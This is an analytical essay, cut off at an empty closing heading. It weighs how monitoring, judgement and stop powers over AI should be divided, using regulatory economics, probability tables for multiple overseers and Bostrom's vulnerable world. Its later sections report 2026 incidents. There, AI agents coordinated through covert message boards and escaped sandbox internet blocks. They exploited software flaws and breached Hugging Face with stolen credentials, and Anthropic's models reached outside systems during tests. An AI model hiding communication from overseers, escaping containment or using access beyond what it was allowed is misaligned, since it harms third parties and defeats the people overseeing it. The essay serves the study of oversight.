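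The note reaches a more confident conclusion about power. With no competitors, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose misconduct. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have to use weaker ones. It would also become more closely tied to the US government, because the president could give one project more time than each of several. These changes would make it easier for a small group to keep exclusive access to the best models or to install secret loyalties without being discovered.

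As safeguards, the designers of a single project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, or forbid the project from lobbying politicians and investing in the media. Forethought considers these safeguards weaker than competition because the project could abandon them. A monopoly would keep selling good products only as long as its policy required, whereas a company with rivals has to do so to survive.

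A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help with security. It would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. If it grew large enough, it could even have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought expects a single project's model to be harder to steal but more attractive to thieves, and does not know which effect would be greater.

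The note concludes that the overall effect of a merger is "very unclear", but its writers' best guess is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. That guess depends partly on how they compare different disasters. They put the probability of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10 percent. A reader who thinks it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing. The writers also say they could be wrong about whether governments can regulate the race between companies, or whether several projects could all be secure enough.

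Forethought disagrees with people who favour a merger because they think it will happen anyway and want to get it right. Rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two projects could share the revenue and both make a profit. A government that wanted to be involved could use defence contracts. It could also stop the leading project from pulling too far ahead by requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best.

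Forethought also argues that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects. A single project might only do the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with many companies. Several projects might need permission from a central body before training a much more capable system. In the second design, many companies would develop AI but one body would have the power to stop them, so counting developers would give a misleading picture of who controls AI.

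### Keeping several centres of power

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, makes a more general case for dispersing power in *Balance of power* (2025). He says that people fear big government, big business and the mob, although society needs something from each of them. In the past, large organisations were hard to coordinate, and knowledge leaked to competitors as staff moved and rivals copied products. Both kept any one organisation from becoming too strong. Buterin argues that automation is making coordination easier, and that proprietary software is reducing the leaks because a company can now sell a product everywhere while keeping control of how it works.

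He proposes to spread technology deliberately, for example through common technical standards, limits on non-compete agreements, and tools that work with a dominant company's service without its permission. He accepts that spreading powerful technology lets more people cause a disaster with it. He therefore also proposes investing in technology that favours defence, to make a world with many powerful groups safer.

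Dispersing the technology is different from dividing oversight of it. If dozens of organisations had copies of a powerful model, no single one could use it to dominate the others, but nobody could withdraw it either. Buterin's approach could therefore reduce the danger of a coup but weaken stop power, so his case depends heavily on whether defensive technology keeps up.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, add AI itself to the powers that need balancing. They divide society into four actors: people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. Each can hold five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories they tell about events), authoritative and physical. The article maps how these powers flow between the actors and looks for places where AI has upset the balance. It recommends a federal arrangement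 with many centres of authority, in which each actor can check the others.

AI can count as an actor without being conscious or having rights. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues compare it with a company, which lawyers and officials treat as an actor because of what it does in society. AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and choose what news people see, often with little human involvement. Regulators who treat these systems as ordinary products tend to step in only after developers have settled the design and the power that comes with it.

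The four-actor account helps show that power can build up without anyone buying a company or changing a law. If banks, newspapers and ministries all relied on the same model, it would influence all of them, even though they had different owners. However, treating AI as a fourth actor could make power look more divided than it is. An AI system that obeys its developer's chief executive adds to that person's power rather than checking it. Anyone counting an AI monitor as a separate safeguard first needs to know who can change its instructions or switch it off.

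### Why dividing functions could reduce abuse

The simplest reason to have more than one overseer is that honest people make mistakes. In *Multiregulation and Development*, Jean-Jacques Laffont distinguishes between accepting a bad project and rejecting a good one, and asks how to organise two decision makers. Suppose two overseers make mistakes independently, and each would approve 10 percent of dangerous models and reject 10 percent of safe ones. If a release needs approval from both, only 1 percent of dangerous models will get through (0.1 × 0.1), but 19 percent of safe ones will be rejected (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If approval from either is enough, 19 percent of dangerous models will get through and 1 percent of safe ones will be rejected.

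A second overseer can therefore reduce or increase the risk, depending on whether one objection can stop a release. The calculation also assumes that the overseers make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same faulty test, a dangerous model that deceives one will also deceive the other, so the second approval adds no protection.

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) studies regulators who are willing to collude with the firm they oversee. It shows that dividing the tasks and means of monitoring between several such regulators can reduce the damage, even though none of them becomes more honest.

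In a simplified example with invented figures, an AI company has two faults to hide. It will make $10 million if both stay hidden, $3 million if one comes out and nothing if both do. The government can keep an inspector honest by paying at least as much for each report as the company would offer as a bribe for silence.

1. One inspector examines everything and finds both faults. Silence is worth $10 million to the company, so the reward for honesty has to be $10 million. If she finds only one fault, silence is worth $7 million, the difference between 10 and 3.
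2. Now two inspectors each examine a different part of the system. The first finds a fault but does not know whether the second has found the other one.
3. If the second inspector has found and reported his fault, the company has only $3 million left to protect. If he has found nothing, the first inspector's silence is worth $7 million.
4. The first inspector wants a deal that the company will accept in either case, so she can ask for no more than $3 million. A reward of $3 million is then enough to keep her honest.
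5. The same reasoning applies to the second inspector. The government pays $6 million when they find both faults, compared with $10 million for a single inspector, and $3 million instead of $7 million when they find one.

The saving comes from what each inspector doesn't know. A promise of a job, or of continued access to the company's models, could also work as a bribe.

The result holds only under several conditions. Laffont and Martimort assume that the inspectors make "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. An inspector willing to risk a refusal might instead ask for $7 million and hope that her colleague had found nothing. In this example, if the chance that the colleague had found nothing were above three in seven, the gamble would pay more on average than a safe offer, and a reward of $3 million would no longer be enough. The inspectors must also be unable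 to share what they find and bargain together, because if they could, they would act as a single inspector. Finally, someone reasonably honest has to set and pay the rewards.

Separation can also do harm when everyone follows the rules. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (1999), Martimort models two regulators who act one after the other under a government that struggles to keep long-term promises. The two regulators leave the firm they regulate with less profit from its private information than a single regulator would, but they also make the economy less efficient. For AI, this inefficiency might mean that useful products arrive late or never.

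Elected officials need checks besides elections, because an official who can gain enough today may not care about losing the next one. In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*, Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) find that separating the executive from the legislature helps voters only if the two have conflicting interests and both have to agree on a policy.

Suppose a president wants to use a government AI system to spy on opponents and needs a legislative committee's consent. The committee's members would gain little from the spying, so they would lose little by refusing. Voters can make refusal attractive by re-electing members who protect them. *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 1996) describes this as aligning the weaker body's interests with those of the voters. It adds that separation can reveal information. If the president exaggerates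 a threat to justify the system, a committee with access to the same intelligence has a reason to contradict him.

Separating powers can make things worse if the holders don't need each other's consent to act. Persson and colleagues call this a "common pool" problem, the kind that arises when several boats fish the same lake and none has a reason to leave fish for the others. If the president and the committee could each use the AI system without asking the other, the public would have two potential abusers to fear. A race between AI developers is similar because each can take risks with everyone's safety without another's permission. Adding developers would not provide the check in the model unless somebody else had to agree before they took those risks.

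The voting model also makes demanding assumptions. Voters need to learn enough about what officials did to reward or punish them, which is difficult when a government's AI projects are secret. The two bodies must also be unable to agree privately to share the benefits. Such collusion is a particular risk in parliamentary systems, where the government depends on the legislature, and Persson and colleagues say that appointment rules there have to prevent it. These models show that separation can work under stated conditions, but historical evidence is needed to judge how often real regulators meet them.

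### When one state can coerce every body

Critics argue that identity still matters most. A government could divide monitoring, judgement and intervention between three agencies but still appoint all their leaders, provide all their funding and command the police. The division would last only as long as the government wanted it to, so the outcome would depend on what kind of government it was.

Madison had evidence for this objection. Virginia's constitution declared that the three branches should be separate and that none should use the powers of another. Yet the legislature chose the governor and his council, removed two of the council's members every three years, and filled all the main executive and judicial offices. Madison found that no American state had made adequate provision for maintaining in practice the separation its constitution described. He called limits that exist only on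 paper "parchment barriers", as the University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* notes. The reported plan to move senior CAISI officials to the White House raises the same problem, because the centre could remain part of the Commerce Department on paper while its leaders answered to the president's staff.

*The Federalist No. 51* (1788) replies that a government should be arranged internally so that each part keeps the others within their proper roles. It says the members of each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing members of the others. An AI monitor would be harder to coerce if its head had a fixed term, its budget did not depend on the officials it might embarrass, and it could publish findings without their permission. Some powers could also be held outside the country, as with the foreign-held off switches in Bostrom's open global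 investment model.

Supporters of the concentration view can add that the objection describes a case of concentrated power. If one government can dictate what three agencies find and do, the three are in effect one body.

Real independence is possible only in a country where someone can restrain the government. Courts can do this if officials obey them, as can soldiers who refuse unlawful orders. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept a similar limit, since they assume a liberal democracy with a market economy in their proposals and leave other political systems for separate study. If a dictator controlled the courts and the army, the dictator's character would matter far more than the number of agencies. An army of AI systems loyal to one person could put a democracy in the same position, so proponents of the concentration view consider automating armies and police especially dangerous.

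### When the bodies want the same thing

Powers can also be held by many people who all want the same thing. In *The Federalist Papers #48* (1788), Madison quotes Thomas Jefferson, who complained that all the powers of Virginia's government went to its legislature. Jefferson did not think the number of legislators gave any protection: "One hundred and seventy-three despots would surely be as oppressive as one." He wanted to divide powers among several bodies so that none could exceed its legal limits without the others restraining it.

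Separate bodies can fail in the same way if they share an aim. A safety agency, a defence ministry and a developer may all believe that their country must build AGI before China does. Each could examine a dangerous model independently and approve it for that reason. Bodies that recruit the same experts and use the same tests may also make the same mistakes.

Laffont and Martimort's result answers part of this objection. In their model, separating regulators helps even if they are identical in character, because each is unsure what the other has found. An auditor and an agency that are equally open to bribery could therefore be better than either alone. But the result concerns regulators who have to be paid to stay silent. An official who sincerely wants the model released will ignore a warning without being bribed, and so will a second official with the same conviction.

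The remedy for shared convictions is to involve bodies with different stakes in the decision, as in the voting model of Persson, Roland and Tabellini. A rival company has the expertise to find a flaw in a competitor's model and a reason to publicise it, which is partly why Forethought prefers several projects to one. Allied governments might object to taking a risk whose benefits go mainly to the United States. People who would bear the harm without sharing the profits have the clearest reason to object, though they usually have the least access to evidence.

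Parties whose interests conflict with a developer's may misuse the power to stop a release. A rival might exaggerate a danger to delay a competitor, and a foreign government might block a safe system to protect its own industry. If either could stop a release alone, the public would lose some safe and useful models along with the dangerous ones. Rivals could instead have the right to report evidence, while someone with nothing to gain from the delay decides whether to act on it. This would make use of rivals' motive to look for flaws without letting them veto a competitor's product.

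## The view that one body should both monitor and intervene

Advocates of a single overseer would let the body that monitors an AI system also halt it. If rivals report dangers and a neutral official decides how to respond, every warning has to pass between organisations before the system can be stopped. Advocates think these handovers are themselves dangerous.

### Handovers, experts and time

Evidence loses detail when one body passes it to another. Suppose an evaluator notices that an agent has begun probing computers outside its test. She has the logs, knows what is normal for this model and can repeat the test with one setting changed. The agency that can order a stop gets only her summary, which may omit a decisive detail. Trade secrecy or classification may prevent her from sending the logs. If she could order the stop herself, the decision would not depend on another agency reconstructing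 what she already knew.

Experts are also scarce. Splitting a team as small as the European Commission's evaluation unit between a monitor and an enforcer could leave the monitor short of testers or the enforcer unable to understand the findings. Separation could also delay the response, and an agent attacking a network could do most of its damage before the two organisations had conferred.

When several bodies share a duty, each can wait for another to act. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warns that adding guards to a nuclear site can make it less secure. Guards may slacken because they expect a colleague to catch the intruder, which he calls social shirking. Managers may take more risks because the site seems better protected. One failure may also defeat all the guards at once, for example if a new recruit is working for the thieves. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about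 How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that the same problems arise wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task, because people, unlike spare parts in a machine, affect one another's performance.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's ideas by simulating a simple security system as guards were added. Adding guards could make the system less secure because some failures defeated all of them at once, and shirking made this worse. The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs at real sites.

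Giving one body both powers removes the handover between monitoring and intervening, but someone in that body still has to act. OpenAI held both powers over the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in and still missed warnings. A single overseer can also ignore evidence without outsiders finding out, because nobody else has it.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the strongest reason to combine close surveillance with rapid intervention. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

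Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because they require plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Banning nuclear physics would have failed because scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered the method, and nobody could have removed all the world's glass and batteries. At least a few people would have wanted to destroy a city, and many cities would have been lost.

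Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing even the most widely condemned crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall in world economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

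The remedy depends on the source of the danger. If individuals could cause mass destruction, states would have to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. If a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first, domestic surveillance would not help, and some global authority would have to restrain governments. Bostrom says AI could lead to such a weapon.

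He illustrates the first remedy with a deliberately Orwellian "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI systems search the recordings for suspicious activity. An officer at a monitoring station reviews whatever they find and can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The officer who sees the danger can therefore start the intervention immediately. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of the world's economic output.

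Bostrom's argument depends heavily on timing. A blogger might explain how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving only hours or days to respond. A surveillance system would take many years to build, and international agreements can take decades. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its capabilities unused until an emergency.

He limits the case for surveillance to acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and the case for global authority to disputes that could devastate civilisation. He suggests that governments might begin with narrower measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and a rule that only a few closely monitored companies may synthesise DNA. He leaves open whether the benefits of the full system would outweigh its harms.

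The main objection is that a tyrant could use such a system, for example to find rebels. Bostrom calls it "turnkey totalitarianism" because somebody might one day use it to impose totalitarian rule. A world government that fell under the control of one ideology might also never allow anyone to try an alternative. He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a cruder one begun in panic. Designers could also require several independent parties to approve the system's operation, and could show each official only the information she legitimately needs. He does not claim to know how well this would work.

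The multi-party safeguard weakens the case for a single body. If several parties had to approve every interception, the few hours available might run out while they conferred. If they approved general rules in advance and checked the records afterwards, officers could act at once, but an abuse might continue until the next check. Bostrom's argument strongly supports fast and reliable action, but it gives much less support to giving one organisation control of all of it.

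Monitoring frontier AI would require far less surveillance than the Panopticon, at least for now. Few companies can train a frontier model, so a monitor could watch their data centres without watching everyone else. That would change if a developer published the weights of a dangerous model, because anyone with suitable computers could then run it.

### Five holders of a stop power

A simple calculation shows the possible benefits and drawbacks of dividing the power to stop an AI system. Suppose five bodies can each order a stop, and they make mistakes independently. Each wrongly orders a stop 5 percent of the time when a system is safe and misses the danger 20 percent of the time when it is dangerous. These rates are invented.

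If any one of the five bodies can stop the system, a safe system keeps running only when all five leave it alone. That happens in 0.95⁵, or 77.4 percent, of safe cases, so the other 22.6 percent end in a false stop. A dangerous system keeps running only if all five miss the danger, which happens in 0.2⁵, or 0.03 percent, of dangerous cases.

If all five must agree, false stops become rarer but more dangers are missed. A false stop requires all five to make a mistake at once, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about 0.00003 percent. But stopping a real danger requires all five to notice it, which has a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, so the other 67 percent of dangers get through.

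If three must agree, a false stop happens when at least three of the five bodies are wrong. There are ten ways to choose three bodies from five, so the chance of exactly three errors is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or 0.113 percent. Adding the chances of four and five errors brings the total to 0.12 percent. A danger gets through if two or fewer bodies notice it. The chances of none, one or two noticing are 0.03, 0.64 and 5.12 percent, which add up to 5.8 percent.

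For any number of bodies *n*, of whom *k* must agree, the general formulas are:

- False stops: the sum of C(*n*, *j*) × *f*^*j* × (1 − *f*)^(*n* − *j*) for *j* from *k* to *n*.
- Misses: the sum of C(*n*, *j*) × (1 − *m*)^*j* × *m*^(*n* − *j*) for *j* from 0 to *k* − 1.

Here *f* is each body's rate of false stops, *m* is its rate of misses, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* bodies from *n*.

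| Who can order a stop | False stops in safe cases | Misses in dangerous cases |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 5% | 20% |
| Any one of five | 22.6% | 0.03% |
| Any two of five | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 5.8% |
| Any four of five | 0.003% | 26% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 67% |

On these assumptions, requiring two or three of the five to agree produces fewer errors of both kinds than relying on one body, so a single overseer is hard to defend on accuracy alone. Requiring all five to agree, however, misses more dangers than a single overseer does.

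The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose ten of 1,000 cases are dangerous. If any one body can order a stop, there will be about 224 false stops and almost no misses. If three must agree, there will be about one false stop and 0.6 misses. Letting any one body act therefore causes about 390 extra false stops for each additional danger it catches. That might be worthwhile if a false stop means a short pause and a miss means a catastrophe, but it would be much harder to justify if every false stop permanently removed a useful product.

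### Shared evidence and delay

The bodies will not make independent mistakes if they all rely on the developer for evidence. Suppose that in 10 percent of dangerous cases no body can see the danger from the developer's records, and that in the rest each body independently has a one in nine chance of missing it. Each body still misses 20 percent of dangers overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9), but having five of them gives much less protection than if their mistakes were independent. If any one can order a stop, the share of dangers missed rises from 0.03 to 10 percent. If three must agree, it rises from 5.8 to 11 percent.

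Adding overseers cannot bring the share of missed dangers below 10 percent while they all read the same records, but a whistleblower or direct access to the model could. One body with its own access that missed only 8 percent of dangers would outperform all five overseers together.

Social shirking, in which each body relies on the others to be careful, could have a similar effect. If it raised each body's miss rate from one in five to one in three, a rule requiring three of five bodies to agree would miss 21 percent of dangers, slightly more than the 20 percent that one attentive body would miss.

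Each approval also takes time. If every body needs four hours and they work one after another, three approvals take 12 hours and five take 20. Approvals arrive much faster if the bodies work at the same time. Suppose each body's response time follows an exponential distribution (a standard model of waiting times) with an average of four hours. The first of five answers then arrives after 48 minutes on average, the third after just over three hours and the fifth after just over nine. Each additional approval still adds delay, but three approvals from five bodies can arrive sooner than an answer from a single body. This works only if all five receive the evidence at once and have staff on duty.

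### The unilateralist's curse

The high rate of false stops when any one body can act is an example of a wider problem. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that a group of well-meaning people will act too often if each can act alone. They imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the most optimistic one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, which decides the matter for everyone.

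In their model, each of *N* agents estimates the value of an action with random error. If *p* is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one agent does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a *p* of 5 percent and five agents, this is the 22.6 percent in the table. The chance rises quickly when the action is harder to judge. If the harm is as large as the typical error in the estimates (one standard deviation), each agent has a 16 percent chance of misjudging it, and the chance that at least one of four agents will go ahead is about 50 percent.

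The unilateralist's curse applies to releasing AI models as well as stopping them. If five companies can each release a dangerous capability, the least worried company will decide when the public faces it. This is a drawback of having several independent AI projects, and a reason to put releases under a common authority even if development stays divided. The reverse problem arises when every overseer can veto a stop, because the least worried of five overseers can then keep the system running.

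Giving the decision to one member removes the group's bias towards action. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that the tallest person decides, which in their model does almost as well as much more complicated methods. This supports having a single overseer, but that person's errors and prejudices would then affect everybody. A majority vote guards against these better because it follows the middle opinion, and with five agents it comes close to the best possible result. Agents who cannot vote can instead demand stronger evidence before acting alone. Overseers who did this would order fewer false stops but miss more dangers.

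*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that history does not support the warning. Bostrom and colleagues concede that discouraging people from acting alone might not have made history go better. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most of his colleagues with access to them probably opposed publication. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of those who acted alone better than the failures. They add that acting alone may have been useful in the past because other pressures made people too deferential. Ellsberg also revealed evidence and had no power to end the war himself. A law could limit who may halt an AI system while letting any employee report a danger.

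### Veto players

Requiring more approvals protects whatever is already happening. Tsebelis (1995) defines veto players in *Decision Making in Political Systems* as the individuals or groups who must agree before the status quo can change. Each accepts only changes it prefers to the status quo, so a change is possible only if all of them prefer it. Adding a veto player can rule out some changes but cannot make new ones possible. Tsebelis (2002) explains in *Veto Players* that large changes become harder as veto players grow more numerous, disagree more with one another and become more united internally.

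The European Union shows how much the number of veto players can matter. When the Council of Ministers decided by unanimity, every government was a veto player. The Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting, and *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) credits this change with hundreds of new laws and the completion of the single market within five years.

Tsebelis does not argue for either many or few veto players. People will want the status quo to be hard to change if they like it and easy to change if they don't. If three agencies must agree to stop a model that is already running, their vetoes protect the developer. If the same three agencies must agree before the model can launch, their vetoes protect the people it might harm. The number of approvals therefore matters less than whether the model runs when the agencies disagree.

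Some additional veto players do not affect which changes can be agreed. Suppose no testing period is required, and a developer that would accept two weeks must agree on a period with an agency that wants twelve. An auditor who prefers eight weeks will accept any period that both of them prefer to having no requirement. Tsebelis says that the other two have "absorbed" such a player, and requiring the auditor's approval would take time without adding a check.

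### Temporary stops with later review

A temporary stop can combine the speed of one overseer with the judgement of several. One body halts the system on its own evidence, and other bodies then decide whether to continue the halt. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo an action, although undoing mistakes still takes resources.

In the example of five independent bodies, any one could be allowed to order a 48-hour stop, while an extension would need three to agree. If the bodies did not change their judgements, 22.6 percent of safe systems would be stopped, but only 0.12 percent would stay stopped after 48 hours. The bodies would never stop 0.03 percent of dangerous systems, and 5.8 percent, including those never stopped, would be running after 48 hours. Better evidence gathered during the pause could reduce both the share of safe systems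 that stay stopped and the share of dangerous systems that run afterwards.

Later review covers only stops that happened, so it cannot correct a failure to stop. If only one body could order a temporary stop and it missed 20 percent of dangers, the reviewers would never see those cases. More than one body should therefore be able to order a short stop, even if one of them does most of the monitoring.

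The pause also has to do little enough harm that many false alarms are tolerable. Pausing a training run or delaying a release usually loses time and money. Switching off a model that a hospital uses to treat patients could hurt people immediately, so the hospital would need a fallback. A pause also has to be physically possible, and it no longer is once thousands of strangers have copies of the weights.

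Reviewers need their own access to the logs, the model and the staff. If they see only the report from the body that ordered the stop, they are likely to repeat its mistakes. The US Commerce Department lifted its June restrictions on Anthropic's models within the month, but it made that decision itself rather than giving it to another body.

The rules must also settle what happens if the reviewers cannot agree. If the stop expires by default, reviewers who favour the developer can end it by doing nothing, but if it continues, reviewers who oppose the developer can turn an emergency measure into a ban. Legislators writing emergency powers, such as those in the SAFE AI Act, must decide which mistake would be harder to repair. Automatic expiry suits a routine product, but the case for keeping a system off until reviewers agree to restart it is stronger when the system might escape control. In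 either case, the body that ordered the stop should not be able to renew it alone on the same evidence.

Bostrom and colleagues describe a similar approach from 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The suspension lasted until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for continuing the work. This shows that experts can accept a pause while a wider group settles the rules. It is weaker evidence about emergencies, because the scientists stopped voluntarily and had months to deliberate.

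The power to switch off a model for two days would also be less useful to a would-be tyrant than Bostrom's surveillance system, because it does not let its holder read users' conversations or give the model new orders. A government could still punish a company by stopping its products repeatedly, so the company needs a court or another independent body that can quickly lift an unjustified stop.

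## How private, public and hybrid controllers used these powers in 2026

In 2026, AI companies and the US government both used the power to stop AI systems, and outsiders had little chance to check their decisions. OpenAI let a test continue after its staff saw agents exchanging messages without permission, and agents taking the same test later broke into Hugging Face. The Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June and then decided for itself when to lift the restrictions. In September, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety that leaves almost all the work to the companies.

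### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI trained and tested agents in sandboxes connected to Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for agents to install. On 12 May, an agent could not do its task because it could not reach a protein database, so it saved a note in Artifactory asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. By 26 May, agents had used these notes to help one another exploit a flaw in Artifactory and gain internet access that OpenAI had meant to block.

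At about the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed several instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but the board stayed in place until July.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. They saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

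On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded and crashed Artifactory. Responders then found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws they knew about, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not yet understand that the agents had built a message board or why it mattered. The next day, agents found a new way onto the internet and made another message board out of folder names.

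Between 10 and 13 July, agents looking for the answers to ExploitGym found Hugging Face users' credentials on the internet and used them to break into the company's systems. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that the company had told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was.

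OpenAI also did not know at first that its agents were involved. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI to stop the active ExploitGym tests, and on 20 July its responders found stolen credentials that linked its agents to the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

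The decision to stop the tests came nearly eight weeks after the first sighting and 22 days after the June alert. Judging the evidence took up most of this time. Responders stopped the active tests shortly after investigating the alert of 19 July.

Warnings didn't have to leave OpenAI, but they still had to pass between people inside the company. The team that saw the message board in May, the on-call staff who assessed the alert in June and the leaders who handled the crash in July each had part of the evidence, but nobody combined it in time. Handovers are dangerous, as advocates of a single overseer say, but a large organisation also has many internal handovers.

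OpenAI also had better monitors that it was not using on these tests. These chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may overstate how well the monitors would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had since improved them using what it learned from the incident.

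In June, the test continued because nobody thought there was enough reason to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its rules so that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It has also written clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Eventually, it wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. OpenAI still decides which alerts count as severe, and no outside body has to approve a restart.

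### Self-imposed pauses and outside investigators

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions, on the latest models it intended to release. It also moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and the company said the changes had caused significant costs and delays. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also delaying the release of Astra.

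These pauses are evidence that a company will sometimes stop profitable work, but they came after the harm, when OpenAI was under legal and public pressure. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI also chose the conditions for ending the pauses and judged whether it had met them.

OpenAI let three outside investigators examine its internal records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they spent a total of six days on the company's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. METR says it took no payment from OpenAI for the work, according to CNBC (2026).

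The investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered 26 June to 13 July, which excludes both the sighting in May and the shutdown in late July. They studied how the agents behaved and reasoned, not why OpenAI's staff let the test continue. OpenAI could redact their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

Other outsiders found things that OpenAI had missed. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, discovered that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers as early as 13 May. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that two outside experts agreed that the behaviour matched OpenAI's agents, though researchers found no sign that this early attempt led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the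 13 May event. Its August report described an agent using a stolen credential that day to look for a file, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further.

The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found similar activity at RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after the group had found the activity. Outsiders could discover it because the agents left traces on other organisations' public services. They would have had much less chance of detecting agents that stayed inside OpenAI's network.

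Hugging Face could not see OpenAI's logs, so it could go to the police only after the attack. No public body had to approve the test, and none could stop it quickly. After the break-in, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into AI companies.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own test transcripts for similar behaviour. It has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic disclosed the first three, from tests dating back to April, on 30 July. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

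Anthropic performed the first two steps of oversight itself, choosing which transcripts to search and deciding which events amounted to unauthorised access. The company deserves credit for publishing embarrassing results, since outsiders might never have found them. But the four cases are only the ones it found and recognised, and OpenAI's experience shows that a developer can overlook attacks by its own agents. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too, but that companies still largely control what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

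The investigators are also small compared with the companies. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, although CNBC reports that it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that auditors who publish an unfavourable report have to wonder whether they will lose business. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to place outside evaluators in their offices, but there is no agreed standard for the evaluators' access or funding.

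### The dismissals at OpenAI

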